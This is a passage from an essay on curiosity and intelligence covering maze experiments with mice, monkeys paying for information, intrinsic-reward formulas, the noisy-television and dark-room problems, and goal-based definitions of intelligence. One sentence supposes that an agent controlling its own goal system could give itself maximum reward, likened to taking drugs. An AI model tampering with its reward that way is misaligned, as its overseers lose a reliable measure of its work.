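The route to the water is better evidence that the mice knew the maze. All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds, and after about ten rewards they could usually get there efficiently. By late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips from the entrance were perfect. Each perfect trip required six correct choices among three directions, or 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Mice that have to turn a small wheel one way or the other when a light comes on need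 about 10,000 trials to learn a task that requires only one bit. The difference is large, though some of it probably arises because mice naturally live in tunnels and don't turn wheels.

To test whether the mice were following their own scent to the port, the researchers rotated the whole maze by 180 degrees for four mice that knew the route, so that any scent trail would lead to the opposite dead end. Three went to the correct place first, and the fourth went there after one visit to the wrong place. Over the next hour or so, the mice visited the wrong place more often, which suggests that they had noticed some cues in the maze but didn't depend on them.

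At least five of the thirsty mice also improved suddenly. One found the water port after 75 seconds, but 2,070 seconds had passed before it abruptly began taking long, direct routes to the water from distant parts of the maze five times as often as before. It evidently learned the maze's layout and the presence of water at different times.

Most mice began their first direct run home at a dead end, as deep in the maze as they could be. This also impressed Rosenberg and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence of a remembered route than it seems, because a mouse that rarely turns back except at dead ends will nearly always start its last run home from one. If it chose evenly between the two ways forward at each of the six junctions, it would get home directly about once in 64 tries, and the mice often visited dozens of dead ends on a single trip.

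The experiment leaves an important gap because the unrewarded mice never had a reason to show what they had learned. Adding a water port for them halfway through the night would have repeated Tolman's experiment. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap, using a labyrinth that researchers can rearrange. Mice learned a complex route within a few rewards, and a computer model of their behaviour suggested that much of the learning had happened before the first reward, as they built up a model of the maze. This conclusion depends on whether the computer model describes the mice correctly, and the study is a preprint. Mice born without a neocortex or hippocampus, brain regions that researchers usually credit with such learning, could still learn the routes, though they explored less efficiently and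 took longer.

Animals can also use such knowledge to escape danger. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned which route to a shelter was shortest while freely exploring an unfamiliar arena. They had not yet met any threat there, so they couldn't have learned the route from a successful escape. When researchers later frightened them, they tended to take the shorter route. Together with the rat results, this is strong evidence that animals can build a world model from experience, without external reward, and use it when a need arises.

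### Paying for useless information

A well-fed mouse has little to lose by exploring, so its wandering doesn't show how much it values what it learns. Researchers can measure that value better by making the animal choose between information and something else.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave two rhesus monkeys a choice of two coloured targets. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed how much water was coming, while choosing the other brought up a symbol that meant nothing. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey received either a large or a small amount of water, with equal probability whichever target it chose. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it nearly every time.

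A second task tested whether the monkeys wanted to know so that they could get their mouths ready for the water. An informative symbol always appeared before the water, so they could prepare either way, and they chose only whether to have the information at once or after a delay. They still preferred to know at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched to the other colour, so they hadn't just liked the look of the first one.

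These monkeys gave up no water for the information, but those studied by Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, reliably accepted less water to see the result of a gamble early, even though seeing it did not change the outcome. The University of Rochester reports that they gave up about 25 per cent of the water, which surprised the researchers. Jennifer Bussell and colleagues later found that mice will also give up water to learn from an odour whether a reward is coming. According to the Zuckerman Institute, where Bussell did this research, the longer a mouse had to wait for its drink, the more likely it was to choose the information.

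These animals may want good news rather than knowledge for its own sake. A symbol that always comes before a large drink could become attractive in itself, just as a light that comes before food becomes attractive to a pigeon. If the pleasure of seeing that symbol outweighs the disappointment of seeing the other one, the monkey will choose the informative colour without caring about information as such. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention this possibility and say their experiment can't rule it out. They also consider that monkeys may dislike uncertainty, which would fit the mice that minded more when the wait was longer.

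Experiments with pigeons make the good-news explanation more plausible. Jessica Stagner and Thomas Zentall found that pigeons preferred an option that gave food on 20 per cent of trials and signalled in advance whether food was coming to one that gave food on 50 per cent of trials with no useful signal. The pigeons gave up more than half the food they could have had, for a signal that meant no food four times out of five. They may have been unable to resist the signal for food.

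A choice between two coloured targets also tests a very narrow kind of curiosity. *To know or not to know* recommends more open-ended experiments, closer to what animals do outside the laboratory. A mouse in a labyrinth can learn many things that are neither good nor bad news, such as where a tunnel ends.

### Does learning need an inner reward?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that their mice got some intrinsic reward from patrolling the maze. This is a reasonable guess, but hard to test. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* points out that researchers often treat an animal's exploration as the sign that it is curious. If exploration is the only evidence of curiosity, then curiosity does little to explain why the animal explores.

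The mice were most likely to go back into the maze as soon as they reached the cage, and about a quarter as likely a minute later. This conflicts with some researchers' suggestion that the drive to explore works like hunger, building up until exploration satisfies it. If it worked that way, a mouse would be least inclined to go back in just after coming out. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the mice may have gone home only to check that their way out was still open. They propose keeping mice out of the maze for some hours to see whether they then explore more.

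Even if exploring is rewarding, the reward may not be what makes the animal learn. It could keep the mouse moving through the tunnels while its brain would record the layout anyway. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista et al., 2025) provides the best evidence for separating reward from learning. The researchers held each mouse's head still while it ran on a floating ball surrounded by screens. Running moved the mouse through virtual corridors with natural patterns on the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. The corridors appeared in random order and moved at a fixed speed while the mouse ran, so it had little control over what it saw.

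Some of these mice learned to lick for water in only one of the corridors. Others saw the same corridors without being thirsty or getting any water. Zhong and colleagues recorded up to 90,000 brain cells at a time and found much the same changes in most visual areas of both groups. After training, many more cells in one region responded differently to the two corridors' patterns. This didn't happen in mice that had run through corridors with plain stripes. The main difference between the groups was in a region further forward, where only the mice that got water developed a signal that predicted the reward.

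In a separate experiment, 11 mice ran through the natural patterns for ten days without reward, 7 ran through striped corridors, and 5 did neither. All the mice then trained for five days with one natural pattern that meant water. The first group learned much faster and could tell the two corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for the water, while the others could not. By the end, all three groups did well. Running through the natural patterns without reward had therefore made the mice quicker to learn, which is close to what Tolman and Honzik found, although these mice had learned about patterns rather than a layout.

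Running, handling or familiarity with the equipment probably doesn't explain this advantage, because the mice in striped corridors had all three but didn't learn about the patterns they would later need. Both groups could also have enjoyed running. The groups were small, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim to have excluded every inner reward. Many brain cells responded strongly to new patterns and less as the patterns became familiar, whether or not the mice got water. This signal might work as an internal reward for seeing something new, or it might only reflect that the brain had not yet adapted to the pattern.

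## Is curiosity itself a goal?

Anyone who wants to keep goals in the definition of intelligence has a good reply to the evidence from mazes and ball rolling. Perhaps the animals did have a goal, to learn something or to enjoy themselves, and observers missed it because they expected the goal to be food. A mouse wandering through a labyrinth would then be achieving its goal just as much as a mouse heading for the water port.

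The reply also makes evolutionary sense. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gives the example of a baby who sees a box of sweets on top of some kitchen furniture. The baby can't stand up yet and thinks of chairs as obstacles. If he only tried to get closer to the sweets, he would crawl to the furniture and reach up. He does better to forget the sweets for a few months and play with whatever is around, because by then he may be able to walk, push a chair and climb it. Animals often can't know in advance which skills will lead to food, so a drive to explore could help them survive even though most exploring produces nothing useful.

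"It wants to learn" is vague, but researchers in AI have turned it into formulas that predict what a curious agent would do.

### Four formulas

In reinforcement learning, the reward at each step can have two parts, *r* = *r*ₑ + β*r*ᵢ. The external part, *r*ₑ, comes from the environment, such as points in a game. The agent calculates the intrinsic part, *r*ᵢ, itself, and β sets how much that part counts. According to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what those stimuli mean. For example, a strange noise can be rewarding just because it differs from what the agent expected.

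The simplest formula rewards prediction error, an idea the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used in 1990. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what then happened. This quantity, called surprisal, is high when the agent was badly wrong.

A second formula rewards learning progress, which is how much an update to the agent's model reduces the model's error. Schmidhuber switched to this formula in 1991. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), he described learning progress as the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter way to encode everything it has observed. Newton's law of gravity, for example, greatly shortens a record of falling apples. Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed that something similar drives curiosity in people and other animals. On their account, a learner roughly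 estimates which activity is currently improving its predictions or skills the most, and usually chooses that one.

Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. If *q* is the probability of each hypothesis before the observation and *p* is its probability afterwards, the gain is the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) over all hypotheses. Schmidhuber and his colleagues used information gain as a reward in 1995.

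The fourth formula, empowerment, measures an agent's control over what happens next. Researchers usually define it as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the states that follow, max *I*(*A*; *S*′), where the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. An agent that can move to any of four squares has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and one that is walled in has none. Unlike the other three, this formula doesn't reward learning. An animal that knew a maze perfectly could still prefer a junction to a dead end because the junction gives it more options.

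### Three boxes

Suppose an agent can open three boxes as often as it likes, and each shows a red or a blue light. The first always shows red, and the agent knows it. The second shows red or blue at random each time it is opened, with equal chances, and the agent knows this too. The third always shows the same colour, but the agent doesn't know which and considers the two equally likely.

| Reward for opening the box | Always red | Fair coin | Unknown colour |
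|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0 bits | 1 bit every time | 1 bit the first time, then 0 |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit the first time, then 0 |

An agent that seeks prediction error gets −log₂ ½ = 1 bit of reward from every toss of the coin. It may open the third box first, since the expected reward is also 1 bit, but after that it tosses the coin forever. After 1,000 tosses it has collected 1,000 bits of reward and learned nothing about the coin.

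An agent that seeks information gain ignores the coin, because a toss doesn't change what it believes about the coin. It opens the third box once. If the light is red, the probability that the box always shows red goes from ½ to 1, and the gain is 1 × log₂(1/½) = 1 bit. After that, the agent can't learn anything more from any box, so it has no reason to open another. An agent that seeks learning progress does the same, because its error for the third box falls from 1 bit to 0, while its error for the coin stays at 1 bit.

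The example is simple because the agent knows that the coin is fair. If it initially thought every degree of bias equally likely, it would expect to gain about 0.28 bits from the first toss, about 0.20 from the second and less from each later toss. An agent that seeks information would therefore toss an unfamiliar coin for a while before losing interest. A more capable learner might find a pattern where a simpler one finds only noise. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to a simple statistical learner although a short program can generate them.

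It also matters what the information is about. The agent learns from each toss how the coin landed. If that counts as information, every toss is worth 1 bit, as it is to the agent that seeks prediction error. Similarly, the monkeys that gave up water to see early how a gamble had turned out learned nothing that would help with the next gamble. If they were seeking information, it was not only information about lasting features of the world.

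### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. One agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and the better of the two main versions scored more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although points played no part in its training.

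The agents also learned to avoid dying in the games. Death sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could easily predict. Anyone watching would have said they wanted to survive, and would have predicted their behaviour quite well, but their reward did not include survival.

Burda and colleagues pointed out that if events are random, even an agent with a perfect model will keep earning this reward and will seek out whatever is most random. They tested this in a maze of nine rooms with an external reward in the last one. Agents without curiosity never found it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that changed its channel at random. This drastically slowed the agents' learning, though some still learned to reach the external reward if the experiment ran long enough.

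Schmidhuber had already explained this failure in 1991, when he proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. The difficulty since then has been to estimate improvement quickly and with little computation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tried rewarding a different kind of error. The agent predicts how a fixed, randomly generated network will respond to the current image. A familiar image then stops being rewarding even if the agent can't predict when it will appear, but a screen that never shows the same image twice can remain rewarding. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it.

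Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to learning progress. Their agent has one network that predicts the next observation and another that estimates what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is that estimate minus the current error. In one test, the agents controlled a car in a valley, and in the noisy version an extra action froze the car and displayed random numbers. An agent with one of the kinds of curiosity used in 2018 visited 91 per cent of the possible combinations of position and speed without noise but only 13 per cent with it. The agent that sought learning progress visited 77 per cent without noise and 67 per cent with it.

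It therefore performed much better with noise but explored less when there was none. These figures are averages of only five runs, and Hou and colleagues still call the noisy television an open problem. They also say their reward rises and falls with information gain, which is more than they prove. Their theorem shows, under certain assumptions, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that each is zero exactly when the other is. A larger reward could still go with a smaller gain.

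### Expected free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from almost the opposite idea. According to his free-energy principle, living things act in ways that keep their surprise low. Surprise here means surprisal, which the agents of 1990 and 2018 tried to increase. Free energy is easier to calculate than surprise and is never lower, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too.

When a creature plans ahead, it has to consider observations that it hasn't made yet. For this Friston and others use expected free energy, which combines curiosity with preferences. Leaving out some terms, the formula is

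*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of log₂ *P*(*o*)),

where *P*(*o*) is the probability that the creature's preferences assign to an outcome *o*. The creature chooses the plan with the lowest *G*. Preferences take the form of probabilities, so a creature that prefers to be warm is treated as one that expects to be warm. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) also separates the information gained about the current state of the world from the information gained about how the world works.

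The three boxes show how the two parts trade off. Suppose the agent prefers red light to blue, and only information about how the boxes work counts. *P* is 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue if the preference is mild, and 0.9 and 0.1 if it is strong.

| *G* for opening the box once | Always red | Fair coin | Unknown colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference for red | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Strong preference for red | 0.15 | 1.74 | 0.74 |

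The coin and the unknown box are equally likely to show blue, but the unknown box's penalty is 1 bit lower because the agent would learn something from it. That is enough to make the agent try the unknown box if it only mildly prefers red, but if its preference is strong, it stays with the box it knows is red. Curiosity is therefore only one of this agent's motives, and a strong preference for red can outweigh it.

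Whether removing the agent's preferences leaves pure curiosity depends on how one removes them. If the agent likes red and blue equally, *G* is 1 for the red box, 1 for the coin and 0 for the unknown box, so the agent opens the unknown box. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent without preferences as liking whatever it predicts will happen. *G* then depends only on how noisy the lights are. It is 0 for both the red box and the unknown box, so the agent has no reason to find out what the unknown box contains. The theory itself is unsettled on related points. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) observes that researchers use several formulas for expected free energy without clearly identifying which one is basic.

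### Why not sit in the dark?

A creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The dark room is the reverse of the noisy television, which traps an agent that seeks surprise. An agent that seeks learning progress should eventually leave both. Schmidhuber calls both boring because neither allows any further improvement in prediction.

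Friston's supporters usually reply that surprise depends on the creature's own model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that this model includes inherited or learned expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration. Someone locked in a dark room would find it very surprising in this sense, even if nothing in the room changed. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not. This reply assumes that evolution has given each species preferences and that we can describe them as expectations. These preferences explain most of the difference between the person and the bat, since the rule "minimise surprise" is the same for both.

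Another reply relies on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that a creature that minimises prediction error over the long term will investigate its surroundings and so leave the room. This assumes less about which outcomes the creature prefers, but it works only if there is something left to learn. Even then, a strong enough preference for darkness would keep the creature in the room, just as a strong preference for red kept the agent at the red box.

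Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled optimism*, proposed a third reply. As Sun and Firestone describe it in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, creatures tend to predict good outcomes, such as a full belly. A hungry creature's prediction is wrong, but it can make the prediction true by eating. This requires the creature to keep predicting a full belly while its stomach signals that it is empty, and we don't normally expect predictions to work this way. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that a creature that seeks out dark rooms would also count as "optimistic", because it expects to sit in the dark. "Optimism" then means little more than having preferences.

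Critics doubt that these replies are enough. Sun and Firestone (2020) note that people dance, read poetry and ride roller coasters, and argue that not all such motives reduce to exploration that is useful later. Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or require impossibly large calculations. He thinks the free-energy principle might escape the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is not literally true. Oudeyer adds that the theory requires a learner to begin with the full range of possible hypotheses, but the baby looking at the sweets can't yet imagine using a chair.

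The replies show that a creature can minimise surprise and still leave the room. But a creature with different preferences would stay, so the principle predicts neither behaviour until someone specifies the preferences. If researchers infer those preferences from what the creature does, they can make the principle fit any result.

### Every behaviour maximises something

The claim that a playing animal has a goal can become empty in the same way. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, meaning a rule that scores outcomes. One such rule gives an animal's whole history, including everything it perceives and does, a score of 1 if the animal does at every point what it would in fact do there, and 0 otherwise. The animal's actual behaviour then always gets the highest score. The same method works for a rock lying in a field or a robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers.

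This is a worse problem than the all-zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning, because these made-up goals give a lower score to anything the animal wouldn't have done. Requiring a goal to favour what the animal actually does therefore won't exclude them.

Such a score is useless because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the animal will do. "The mouse explores because it wants to learn" is just as useless if the only evidence of what it wants to learn is where it goes. The claim is informative only if it rules out some behaviour the animal might have shown, so researchers need to measure what the animal is supposedly maximising independently of the behaviour they want to explain.

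The formulas for curiosity make it possible to test what an animal is seeking. A researcher could give an animal a version of the three boxes, with objects it likes equally. If it seeks prediction error, it should keep returning to the box whose contents change at random. If it seeks lasting information, it should investigate the unknown box until it knows what is there, then lose interest. An animal that visited all three equally for days would count against both explanations.

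Some studies of people already provide this kind of evidence. Oudeyer cites experiments in which 17-month-old children paid more attention to artificial language patterns they could learn than to ones they couldn't. A child who sought prediction error should have preferred the unlearnable patterns, so this result counts against that formula and in favour of learning progress. Infants in another study preferred sequences of intermediate complexity. Schmidhuber suggests a more direct test in which people report how rewarding they find a sequence while they learn to predict it. It would count against his theory if their interest did not peak when their predictions were improving fastest, or if it continued after their predictions had stopped improving.

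The mice in the labyrinth fail a strict test of this sort. If they had remembered everything and sought only to learn the layout, they would not have returned to dead ends they had already visited while so many remained unexplored. They returned often, perhaps because they had forgotten where they had been or wanted to check whether anything had changed. Both explanations are reasonable, but testing them would require measuring how much the mice forget or changing the maze.

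Claims about pleasure also need evidence beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain. If the only sign that bees enjoy rolling balls is that they roll them, then saying they do it for pleasure adds nothing. The colour test was an improvement because the bees could have failed it, although it is better evidence of reward than of pleasure.

If a formula passed all these tests, we would have good grounds for ascribing curiosity to an agent as a goal, but the agent might not represent that goal. For example, the agents in the 2018 study were trained to increase their prediction error, but they could do so without representing that error.

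### Drives that never finish

Even if curiosity is a goal, it is an unusual one because nothing completes it. An agent can finish finding out what colour the third box shows, but a general drive to gain information has no such end. The agent with three boxes stopped after gaining 1 bit because it had nothing left to learn, and it would have continued if there had been a fourth unknown box.

Oudeyer describes a robot that has both an endless drive to make progress and goals that it can reach. One of the objects around it was a ball that it could move only by pushing a joystick that controlled a toy crane. If the robot had moved at random and been rewarded only when the ball moved, its first reward would have taken far too long. Researchers instead let it set its own goals, such as moving its hand to the right or pushing the joystick a certain way, and choose the ones on which it was making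 the most progress. It began with its hand, discovered the joystick by accident, learned to control the crane, and could move the ball within a few hours. It could succeed or fail at each of these goals, but no amount of progress would have ended the robot's drive to make more.

A goal can lack an end point. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* separates goals of maintaining a condition from goals of achieving something. Staying warm is a goal of the first type, and at any moment an animal is either warm enough or not. Curiosity doesn't have even this kind of success, because no particular state of knowledge is the right one and the animal can only learn faster or slower.

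McCarthy's definition, the ability to achieve goals, therefore fits the robot pushing its joystick better than it fits the drive behind that behavior. Legg and Hutter's version has less difficulty with the drive, because an agent can always get more reward. Sutton accepts that an agent's goals can have an intrinsic component. But if an agent's only goal is to improve its model of the world, then in practice the definition measures how much the agent learns.

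## Why do many researchers define intelligence by goals?

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter considered and rejected defining intelligence as learning, which may seem simpler than defining it by goals if a drive to learn can count as a goal. They had collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, about 70 of them according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Many described someone who adapts to new circumstances, solves new problems or profits from experience. To succeed or profit, a person must have something to achieve, though the definitions rarely say what. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

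One of the definitions that don't mention a goal, from 1921, equates intelligence with a person's capacity for knowledge and the knowledge they have. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They think knowledge counts only if its owner can use it for something. They admit that an agent might be intelligent without any objective, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

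A library stores many facts without being intelligent, which is a good objection to defining intelligence as stored facts. The argument that we can observe intelligence only when an animal pursues a goal is weaker. Tolman and Honzik had to use food to show what their rats knew about the maze, but the rats had learned it without food.

McCarthy's definition is similar to Legg and Hutter's, but he limited intelligence to the "computational part" of achieving goals. This separates it from strength, speed and whatever else success requires. A raven with an injured foot may fail to pull up a string even though it knows what to do. McCarthy also cared about how a system succeeds. He complained that chess programs replaced understanding with huge amounts of computation, and compared people competing to build winning programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies for races. Legg and Hutter's definition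 doesn't depend on how a system succeeds, so they would accept even an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The phrase "a wide range" is vague. Chen warns that words such as "broad" and "complex" make a definition inexact because people can interpret them as they like. Legg and Hutter dealt with this by turning their definition into a formula.

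In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which will be right half the time. If they are biased, a player who keeps track of the results can learn to do better.

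The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the intelligence score.
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all environments. These include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1.
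- V(π, μ) is the total reward we would expect the agent to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other, while agent B expects 0.5 and 0.9. Then

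- A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.116
- B scores 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.091.

B collects more reward in total, but A comes out as more intelligent because it does better in the simpler environment.

Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by pointing out that we already expect intelligent people to prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong on an intelligence test. The weighting also penalises specialists. The chess computer Deep Blue performed very well in one fairly complex environment but was useless in almost all others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it.

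Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore call the formula a definition, not a test. They suggest estimating the score by running an agent in a large sample of environments and using a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate.

### Does the description language matter?

A more serious objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose that another language reverses the two complexities, so the first environment takes 5 bits and the second takes 3. A now scores about 0.041 and B about 0.128, so B counts as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed. With these rewards, A stays ahead only if the first environment's description is more than one bit shorter than the second's.

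Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of language has a limited effect. A program in one language can run in another if we add a translator, which increases the program's length by no more than the translator's own length. That limit may not help much in practice, because even a 10-bit translator could reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

They also suggest using only very simple languages, and expect the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, which do well in many environments. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they haven't found an elegant solution. The choice of language would especially affect comparisons between animals, since animals often do well at some tasks and badly at others. We could probably still say that a crow is more intelligent than a program that acts at random, but a ranking of nutcrackers and pinyon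 jays might depend mostly on the language.

### Whose goals does the formula measure?

Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal without explaining it in words, because verbal explanations don't work well even for dogs. They used reward, as animal trainers do. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns reward. Their formula for intelligence therefore measures how well a system achieves assigned goals, without determining whether it has any goals of its own.

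The formula departs from one of the definitions they started with. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in your life, so a basketball player isn't less intelligent for doing badly in an exam she doesn't care about. The formula gives a low score to any agent that ignores the reward, whatever else it is trying to do. A thirsty mouse that left a water port to explore would lose points for any water it missed, even if it wanted to explore more than anything else.

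*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that real environments don't provide rewards. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain arises inside the person. A more accurate model would include a separate "goal system" that evaluates what is happening and rewards the agent. Legg and Hutter treat this system as part of the environment, both for simplicity and because a perfect agent that controlled it could give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

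The intelligent servant mentioned earlier, whose goals belong to somebody else, is a problem only for someone who insists that an intelligent system must have goals of its own. Neither the formula nor McCarthy's definition requires that. The servant also meets McCarthy's definition when not working, because the ability to achieve the assigned goals remains. Sutton also accepts goals that come from outside. He told Patel that a language model working on a mathematical problem can have the goal of finding a proof, and that it is "in some way given that goal".

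### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went beyond defining intelligence and proposed an explanation of where intelligent abilities come from. They suggested that perception, memory, language and the other abilities we associate with intelligence all serve to maximise reward.

Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose reward is to be less hungry. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them and remember the hiding places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels that would steal the nuts. All of these abilities could serve the same simple goal. Silver and colleagues think goals also explain why animals have particular abilities. For instance, telling crocodiles from logs helps an animal avoid being eaten.

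"Reward Is Enough" acknowledges that one could produce almost any behaviour by inventing a reward for it, such as a point for every correctly identified object. Its stronger hypothesis is that a simple reward in a complicated world will produce abilities that nobody rewarded separately, and that many different rewards will produce much the same abilities. For example, a squirrel that sought to avoid pain would also need to see and move well.

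The best evidence these researchers give is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go. It received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Without separate rewards for good openings or good defence, it discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce several skills. But unlike a squirrel or a rat in a maze, AlphaZero already had the rules of the game and didn't have to discover how its world worked.

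The squirrel is an illustration rather than evidence. Silver and colleagues argue that it must "presumably" have these abilities in order to limit its hunger. Even if they are right, reward may not have produced the abilities during the squirrel's life. A young squirrel hiding nuts in its first autumn has never lived on a winter store, so it can't have learned from experience that hiding nuts prevents hunger later. Silver and colleagues allow for inherited knowledge, such as a newborn gazelle's readiness to run from a lion. But natural selection would then have produced much of the squirrel's ability, and "reward" would have to cover evolutionary success as well as the signals from which an animal learns.

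This makes the hypothesis hard to test. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis was "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its supporters repeated the claim instead of giving specific evidence. His criticism is fair for animals, because almost any useful ability can be said to serve some reward. For machines, researchers could build an agent with one simple reward, put it in a rich environment and see which abilities it develops. But a failure wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns agents that maximise reward well, perhaps by methods nobody has discovered yet.

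Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that maximising reward doesn't explain knowledge, learning or perception, and that Silver and colleagues' hypothesis overlaps with radical behaviourism, the view that psychology should explain behaviour by an animal's history of reward and punishment. The comparison is useful but not entirely fair, because Tolman's opponents thought that reward strengthened particular responses. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can have knowledge and make predictions, and claim only that these ultimately serve reward.

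### Goals that are hard to write as rewards

Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate question. Suppose a robot goes through two rooms, and its task is to turn the same way in both, either left or right. A simple reward would depend only on which room the robot is in and which way it turns.

Two left turns earn more than left then right only if turning left in the second room earns more than turning right there. Two right turns earn more than right then left only if turning right in the second room earns more. These conditions contradict each other, so no reward of this kind can express the task, even though a child would easily understand it.

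We can solve this problem by letting the reward depend on what the robot did earlier. Legg and Hutter's formula already allows this, and one of their examples rewards an agent only when its action differs from the one before. The objection therefore applies only to simple rewards. But once a reward can depend on everything the agent has done, it becomes easier to invent one that fits any behaviour.

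Another difficulty arises when an agent has several goals, such as an animal that has to eat and also avoid predators. Scoring both with a single number requires an exchange rate, such as how much food is worth a one per cent chance of death. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, argues for giving agents a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had already pointed out that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different attitudes to risk and a person's judgement of the result.

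A single reward number is often adequate once someone has chosen the weights. Choosing them is harder if they should change with circumstances, or if no amount of one thing should make up for losing another. For example, if each meal adds a fixed amount to the total, enough meals will outweigh any finite penalty for injuring someone. These problems are good reasons to doubt that one simple reward can describe every goal, but they aren't objections to McCarthy's definition, which doesn't mention reward.

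### Sutton's argument

In his September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that goals are essential because without one there is "no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". An agent learns by trying things and seeing what works, and an action can only work if the agent is trying to achieve something. In his view, a language model in conversation has no standard of right or wrong, so nothing that happens after it responds shows whether the response was right.

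Sutton's argument works better for actions than for predictions. Without a goal, there may be no reason to turn left rather than right. But a forecast of rain is wrong if the day stays dry, even if the forecaster has no interest in the weather. Sutton accepted this point for systems that model the world, because they make a prediction and then observe what happens. He said language models don't do this in conversation, because an unexpected reply doesn't cause them to adjust. However, their errors do lead to adjustments during training. A system without a goal can therefore have better or worse knowledge, even if there is no basis for ranking its actions.

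Sutton's other objection, that predicting text isn't a real goal because it doesn't change the world, seems too strict. An astronomer who wants to predict the next eclipse has a goal, although she can't move the moon. Sutton could reply that she acts to achieve it, for example by building a telescope and deciding where to point it. A language model in training doesn't control which text it receives next. This difference is important, but it concerns whether the system acts, not whether its goal is to change something outside itself.

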